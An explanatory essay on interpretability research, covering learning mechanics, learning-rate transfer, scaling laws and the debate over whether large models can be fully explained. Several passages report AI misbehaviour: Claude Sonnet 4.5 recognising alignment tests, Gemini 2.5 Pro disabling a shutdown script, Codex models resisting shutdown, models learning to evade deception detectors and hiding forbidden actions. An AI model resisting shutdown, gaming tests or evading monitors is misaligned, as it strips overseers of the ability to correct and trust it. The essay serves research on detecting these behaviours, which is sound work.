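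### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how a network's weights change during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. The theory would predict average behaviour and aggregate quantities, such as the loss, rather than the value of every weight. They give five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics.

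| Line of evidence | Example in neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases can be solved exactly | Networks without non-linear functions learn the strongest patterns in the data first | The hydrogen atom |
| Very large systems become simpler | Infinitely wide networks | The ideal gas law |
| Aggregate quantities follow simple laws | Loss falls predictably with more data and compute | Kepler's laws |
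| The effects of training settings can be separated | Learning rates carry over between model widths | The Reynolds number for fluid flow |
| Different systems behave alike | Different image generators produce nearly identical images from the same noise | Phase transitions |

In the limit of infinite width, a network trains in one of two ways, depending on how its initial weights shrink as it gets wider. In the "lazy" case, the internal representations hardly change, and the network fits the data through tiny adjustments to a huge number of weights. In the "rich" case, the representations adapt to the data, and only then are there learned features for interpretability researchers to find.

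One of the simple laws concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. Under the simplest form of gradient descent, sharpness usually rises until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. For a loss of ½hx², where h is the sharpness, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, so x shrinks in magnitude at a sharpness of 19, where the factor is −0.9, and grows at 21, where it is −1.1. Theorists can explain why sharpness stops near this limit, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

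Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. Biologists describe organs and cells that physicists would struggle to derive, but physics explains why some structures are possible and others are not. They also compare training to evolution, since an organism's history explains features that make little sense in isolation.

They hope that the theory will derive four assumptions that interpretability researchers now mostly take for granted, or show where they fail:

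- **Linear representation:** features correspond to directions in the space of activations.
- **Locality:** a feature or circuit occupies a particular subset of components.
- **Sparsity:** each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs.
- **Compositionality:** complex computations are combinations of simpler ones.

Each assumption narrows the search. If locality holds, researchers can ignore most components, and if compositionality holds, they can study one step at a time. But an assumption may hold for only some ways of dividing the network. In He and colleagues' network, each neuron has a single frequency, but the correct answer emerges because errors cancel across many neurons. Researchers would find this mechanism by searching over frequencies but miss it if they looked for a few important neurons.

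### Learning rates and scaling laws

The most useful prediction so far concerns the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Engineers find a good value by trial and error. This is too expensive to do on the largest models, and the best value for a small model usually doesn't work for a wider one.

The reason is that each neuron adds up signals from all the neurons in the previous layer. With common training methods, each weight moves by about the same amount per step, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. A neuron with 4,096 inputs therefore changes 16 times as much as one with 256. Dividing the learning rate for the larger neuron's weights by 16 cancels the difference. Theorists have worked out such rules for every type of weight, in a scheme called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

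Under μP, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as a transformer gets wider. Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 that engineers could tune a model with 40 million weights and use the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. This quantitative prediction saves money on real models, but it isn't yet fully explained, because the theory describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't predict how quickly real ones approach that limit. Recent work suggests that a few statistics of the weights converge quickly and largely determine the best settings.

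Scaling laws are an important case that lacks a predictive theory. The loss of a language model falls as a power of its size, training data and compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.076 for model size, so doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by about 5% if nothing else limits it. Companies use such laws to plan training, but they have to measure the exponents first.

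Theorists have proposed several origins for the exponents in scaling laws, including the number of dimensions in the data, superposition, and the way tasks divide into common and rare skills. The architecture and training method may matter too. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings, and they regard predicting them as the decisive test of any explanation of scaling laws.

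### Objections to a general theory

Some sceptics point out that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, and that experiments on them are unusually easy because researchers can measure every weight. Other sciences also took decades to develop. These arguments are a good reason to keep trying, but they don't show that a theory exists.

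Others object that the networks theorists understand are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of language models will take a long time, but argue that partial theories are useful before then. Learning-rate transfer supports their argument for engineering. The argument is weaker for interpretability, because a rule for choosing the learning rate doesn't identify any of the circuits that training produces.

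A related objection is that the field really needs a theory of data. The modular addition and belief-state results partly support this objection, because both predicted structures came from a precise description of the data. Simon and colleagues agree that such a theory is necessary, but think it must be combined with an account of how networks learn. Zhong and colleagues' results illustrate why, since networks trained on the same addition problems used different methods depending on their attention layers.

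Another objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues expect people and AI to make the main advances together. They add that overseeing AI systems requires a theory people can understand, which would remain true even if AI did most of the work.

The most important objection for circuits is that aggregate laws may be too far removed from meaning. A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all kinds of text. Two models could have the same loss even if one is better at chemistry and the other at legal questions, and the scaling law would not distinguish them. Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They see interpretability as the link between a network's physics and its behaviour, which they compare to psychology. For instance, theorists built simplified models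 of how induction heads form only after interpretability researchers had discovered these heads.

A theory also needs an exact definition of a circuit before it can derive one. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, set out to explain how training selects circuits and concluded that the harder problem is deciding what the units of computation are. Simon and colleagues likewise list a formal definition of features among their open problems. In modular addition, the symmetry of the task supplies the definition by picking out the 56 frequencies. Nobody has found a comparable symmetry behind most of what language models do, such as refusing a request.

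## The dispute over whether large models can be fully explained

A model trained on modular addition has a short explanation partly because the task has a short description. Ordinary writing has no such description, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could fully explain a model trained on it. Some consider full explanation the wrong goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has dropped it to work on narrower safety problems, while other researchers still pursue it.

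### Compressing a model into an explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), argue that interpretability researchers want explanations of huge models to be both detailed and short enough for a person to keep in mind, and that these goals are incompatible. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. They reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, programmers would have solved that problem long ago.

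Critics of summary explanations accept that a summary can identify a model's core features, but worry about what it leaves out. They think much of a model's complexity deals with cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise in those same cases. An explanation can do very well on average and still miss them. If a model gives a billion responses a day and an explanation correctly predicts 99.9% of them, it is wrong about a million.

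Counting supports part of this argument. There are vastly more possible terabyte files than kilobyte texts, so almost no terabyte file has an exact kilobyte description. But a trained model differs from an arbitrary file because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, it can handle new data only by learning regularities, which make compression possible. For example, a few waves account for most of the output of the network that added numbers modulo 113.

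But a short description is not necessarily an explanation. In principle, someone could reproduce that network exactly from its training program, the rule for addition and the random seed without learning that it uses waves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but no easier to understand.

The compression argument also concerns an explanation of the whole model, which nobody has to take in at once. Amodei estimates in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Reading a list of a billion at one per second would take about 32 years, but a researcher studying one behaviour could look up the few that matter. For example, the circuit for closing quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse model has only 12 nodes.

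A commenter on the post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out a weakness in this reply. To be certain about one behaviour, a researcher has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides the explanation, which requires knowledge of the whole model. The commenter once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and heads that work against the right answer. For example, an account of the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small is short, but it wrongly implies that removing them would destroy the behaviour.

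### Whether rare cases follow from general mechanisms

Some rare failures occur when a general mechanism operates outside its usual range. OpenAI researchers predicted that their sparse model would fail to close long nested lists, because it averages a signal over all the preceding text. A good explanation of the mechanism implies failures of this kind, so a compressed explanation still covers them.

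A model can also learn an exception to a rule separately from the rule itself. For example, its training data might happen to teach it to ignore a safety rule whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. A correct account of how the model normally follows the rule would not include the phrase, and a researcher who didn't know the phrase would have little reason to test it.

In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, DeepMind's team suggests that networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also affect performance. The team attributes the field's successes to the legible structure and sees little progress on the rest. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a similar picture of models, but they want the field to receive fewer resources, while DeepMind's team wants to find out how much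 it can do with the legible part.

They would start from higher-level patterns, as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing molecules. The method they favour, representation engineering, finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for instance to make a model more honest. They note that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than their organisation.

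Their objection about rare cases applies to this method too. A single pattern for honesty is a much shorter summary of a model than a circuit is, so it is at least as likely to miss exceptions. But developers can test whether the method changes behaviour without claiming to have explained the model, which is an advantage.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but on a different dataset the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites cases in response where interpretability led to better AI systems. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design improved alternatives to the transformer. These cases disprove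 the claim that the field has produced nothing useful, but they don't show that anyone can explain a large model.

### Whether running a model is the quickest way to predict it

Another argument comes from the study of complex systems. A system is computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to let it run. The Earth's orbit is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a million years without working through every day in between. Some ecologists believe many ecosystems are irreducible. If AI agents in the real world resemble ecosystems, studying their weights may give no better forecast than testing them.

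A system with irreducible details can still follow simple laws on average. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, and ecologists can roughly predict the mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill each gap. Scaling laws for language models are similar, but developers can't use such coarse laws to predict whether a model will deceive a particular user.

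Running a model shows only what happens on the inputs someone tries. One of Gross and colleagues' proofs covered every input to a small transformer. It took far fewer operations than running the model on all of them, but gave a slightly weaker guarantee. Even if no shortcut could predict every output, a proof like this could still give a useful bound.

Nobody has proved that language models are irreducible, and some safety measures would work even if they were. For example, a monitor that reads a model's activations during a run only has to detect a harmful plan before the model carries it out, which doesn't require forecasting far ahead.

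The argument is stronger for agents that work for hours, use tools and react to what they find. Developers can't reproduce everything such an agent will encounter, and a small difference early on can change all its later steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge a related limit. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's probabilities for the next token, but the actions come from a larger system that may include tools and other agents. Even a full explanation of the model might therefore not predict what the system does.

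### DeepMind's turn to particular problems

Eight members of DeepMind's team published *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* on 1 December 2025. They had been disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including their own. The obstacles they list include superposition across layers, self-repair, the errors that remain in sparse autoencoders, and the cost of training models to be interpretable. Most existing methods also struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and repeated use of tools. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, the team's leader, Wiblin calls the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

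The team now starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which it calls a North Star. It then chooses a proxy task, a version of that goal that can be measured on current models. It recommends trying the simplest methods first and stopping open-ended exploration after about two weeks unless there are signs of progress.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for work that researchers can check against concrete safety goals. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Despite a very incomplete understanding of the model, Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition by subtracting a direction in activation space, which they had derived from one pair of contrasting prompts. The rate of misbehaviour then rose to about 8%.

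Interpreting the 8% still requires some understanding, because the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it could then have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. DeepMind's team doubts this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

In another case, the team explained a model's behaviour without needing access to its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

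*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach crowds out research aimed at understanding models. Interpretability methods take more work than simpler methods that ignore a model's internals, but they have to compete with them on the same tasks. The research that survives is then whatever scores best on those tasks, whether or not it explains how the model works.

DeepMind's team replies that a task can measure understanding directly. In one such task, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. The team admits that this test was imperfect. The investigators had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so a good search tool could find the answer.

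A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but thinks too many researchers already prefer such work. It wants to shift the balance without ending reverse-engineering.

DeepMind continued to work on learned features after the change of strategy. Later that month, it released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of open tools that includes autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models. The team's later research updates focus more on behaviour. For instance, it has reported that simple AI agents can reliably find differences in behaviour between two models, and that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, causes many of Gemini's safety-relevant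 properties. Developers can learn from such findings which stage of training to change, but not what mechanism that training produced.

### The case for pursuing full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, a researcher on OpenAI's sparse-circuit project published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* as a personal opinion. The post compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's full state, often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Fully understanding a model could similarly let researchers distinguish between explanations that fit the same outward behaviour, such as that the model is scheming or that it only appears to be.

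The second argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is that developers who know why a safety method works can tell which changes in future models might break it. Those models may differ greatly from current ones, and without that knowledge developers may discover a problem only after the method fails.

The post also disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can test written explanations by simulating activations from them, and test circuits by checking that they are necessary and sufficient. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions for now. The post treats this as room for progress, but a sceptic could cite it as evidence that full explanation is still very far off.

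The researcher cites OpenAI's sparse models as evidence of progress because they perform some tasks with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The Mary and John task is roughly as complex, but its circuit uses 26 whole attention heads with 64 channels each. The post acknowledges that the comparison isn't direct, because OpenAI trained new models to be simple and did not explain an existing one. The next aim is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which might reveal recurring patterns that make GPT-2 easier to explain. The post also acknowledges that full understanding might be impossible.

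A supporter adds in the comments that partial methods may become less useful as developers rely on them. If developers train a model until a deception detector stops firing, the model may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. Someone who understands the cause of the deception could correct that cause directly. This argument is plausible but assumes that researchers can reach that understanding before models become hard to monitor.

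### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption behind such hopes the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle would be false if models relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect behaviour but which nobody can translate into human terms.

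They offer no argument that either form is true. They think interpretability can succeed only if the weak form is true, and that researchers should reconsider their direction if someone disproves it. The principle needs a more exact definition, since it applies only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for future work to define.

They hope to define this class by analogy with computers, any of which can simulate any other given enough time and memory. But simulating a system is easier than understanding it. A person could in principle run Llama-3.1-8B by hand, though at one operation per second a single token would take about 500 years. The person could follow every step and still not know why the model produced that token. The case for Explanatory Optimism therefore can't rest only on people's ability to carry out any computation.

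"Most" is also hard to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can only interpret a network to a chosen degree of precision, by a chosen measure. A developer who wants to steer a model may need only a rough account, while one who has to guarantee its safety may need a much finer one. Two researchers who agree on every experimental result could therefore still disagree about whether they have explained the model, if they chose different measures or degrees of precision.

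### The laboratories' stated goals

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described Anthropic's research at the time as laying foundations, mainly by solving superposition, before seeking a path to larger models. In 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that within five to ten years an "MRI for AI" would have a high probability of revealing problems such as deception, power-seeking and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. He also set a goal for Anthropic that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was worried about timing because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

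In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into parts. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that AI systems have misbehaved outside the laboratory. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions. The team now helps investigators find out what a model was "thinking" at the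 time.

This shift is compatible with Anthropic's 2027 goal, because detecting problems doesn't require a full explanation. Monitoring models for misbehaviour is close to what Amodei described. But the goal depends on finding problems nobody has noticed, which is harder than finding the cause of a known incident. Amodei also didn't define "reliably" or "most", so outsiders have no agreed way to tell how close Anthropic is to the goal.

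Goodfire's stated aim remains more ambitious. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build frontier systems people understand, and the belief that they can do so before companies widely deploy superintelligent models.

### Prediction, control and understanding

People disagree partly because they want different things from interpretability. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger, who worked on distributed alignment search, separates three aims and names the method he considers best or hardest to beat for each.

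| Aim | Method | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A probe trained on labelled activations | The activations contain the information |
| Control | Prompting or fine-tuning, with steering as an alternative | The change produces the desired behaviour |
| Understanding | Distributed alignment search | Part of the network acts like a variable in a proposed algorithm |

Researchers can achieve some of these aims separately. They can use a linear probe to detect harmful requests without explaining how the model will respond to them, and they can change a model's behaviour with a prompt without learning anything about its mechanism. When Geiger gave the talk, he knew of no setting where steering was clearly better than prompting or fine-tuning. The Sonnet 4.5 tests may be one, because it is hard to write test prompts realistic enough that a capable model will not recognise them as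 tests.

The aims are harder to separate when conditions change. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may miss a form of deception that nobody has labelled. The Sonnet result also shows that researchers can control a behaviour and still need to understand the intervention to interpret the result. Pragmatic researchers can address such doubts one at a time with further experiments, but supporters of full explanation expect more doubts to arise as models become more capable and better at recognising tests.

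### Observations that would change each position

A useful test of the compression argument would measure how the length of an adequate explanation grows with the size of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott would be largely right if explanations had to grow as fast as the number of weights to stay equally accurate on rare cases, while full explanation would look more feasible if explanations grew much more slowly. The test has to include rare cases because an explanation of common behaviour could stay short either way.

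| Position | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Large models cannot be compressed into useful explanations | An account written in advance correctly predicts rare failures that ordinary testing missed |
| Partial understanding is enough | Probes and steering fail on important safety tasks where a detailed mechanistic account succeeds |
| Full explanation is attainable | The strictest tests still give scores near zero on small models after years of work |
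| People can understand most of what matters in a model (Explanatory Optimism) | Concepts that determine much of a model's behaviour remain unpredictable to experts, even with extensive teaching and good tools |

DeepMind's team says it would welcome a complex method that verifiably works, so a success like the one in the second row should change its strategy. The evidence in the last row would be hard to interpret, since experts might fail only because no one has found a good explanation yet.

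Anthropic's 2027 goal would be easier to test. One team could plant a range of problems in models, and another could search for them using only the models' internals, without the training data that made the earlier test too easy. The share of problems found and the number of false alarms would make "reliably" and "most" measurable. Planted problems may be easier to find than those that arise naturally, so a high score would be less conclusive than a low one.
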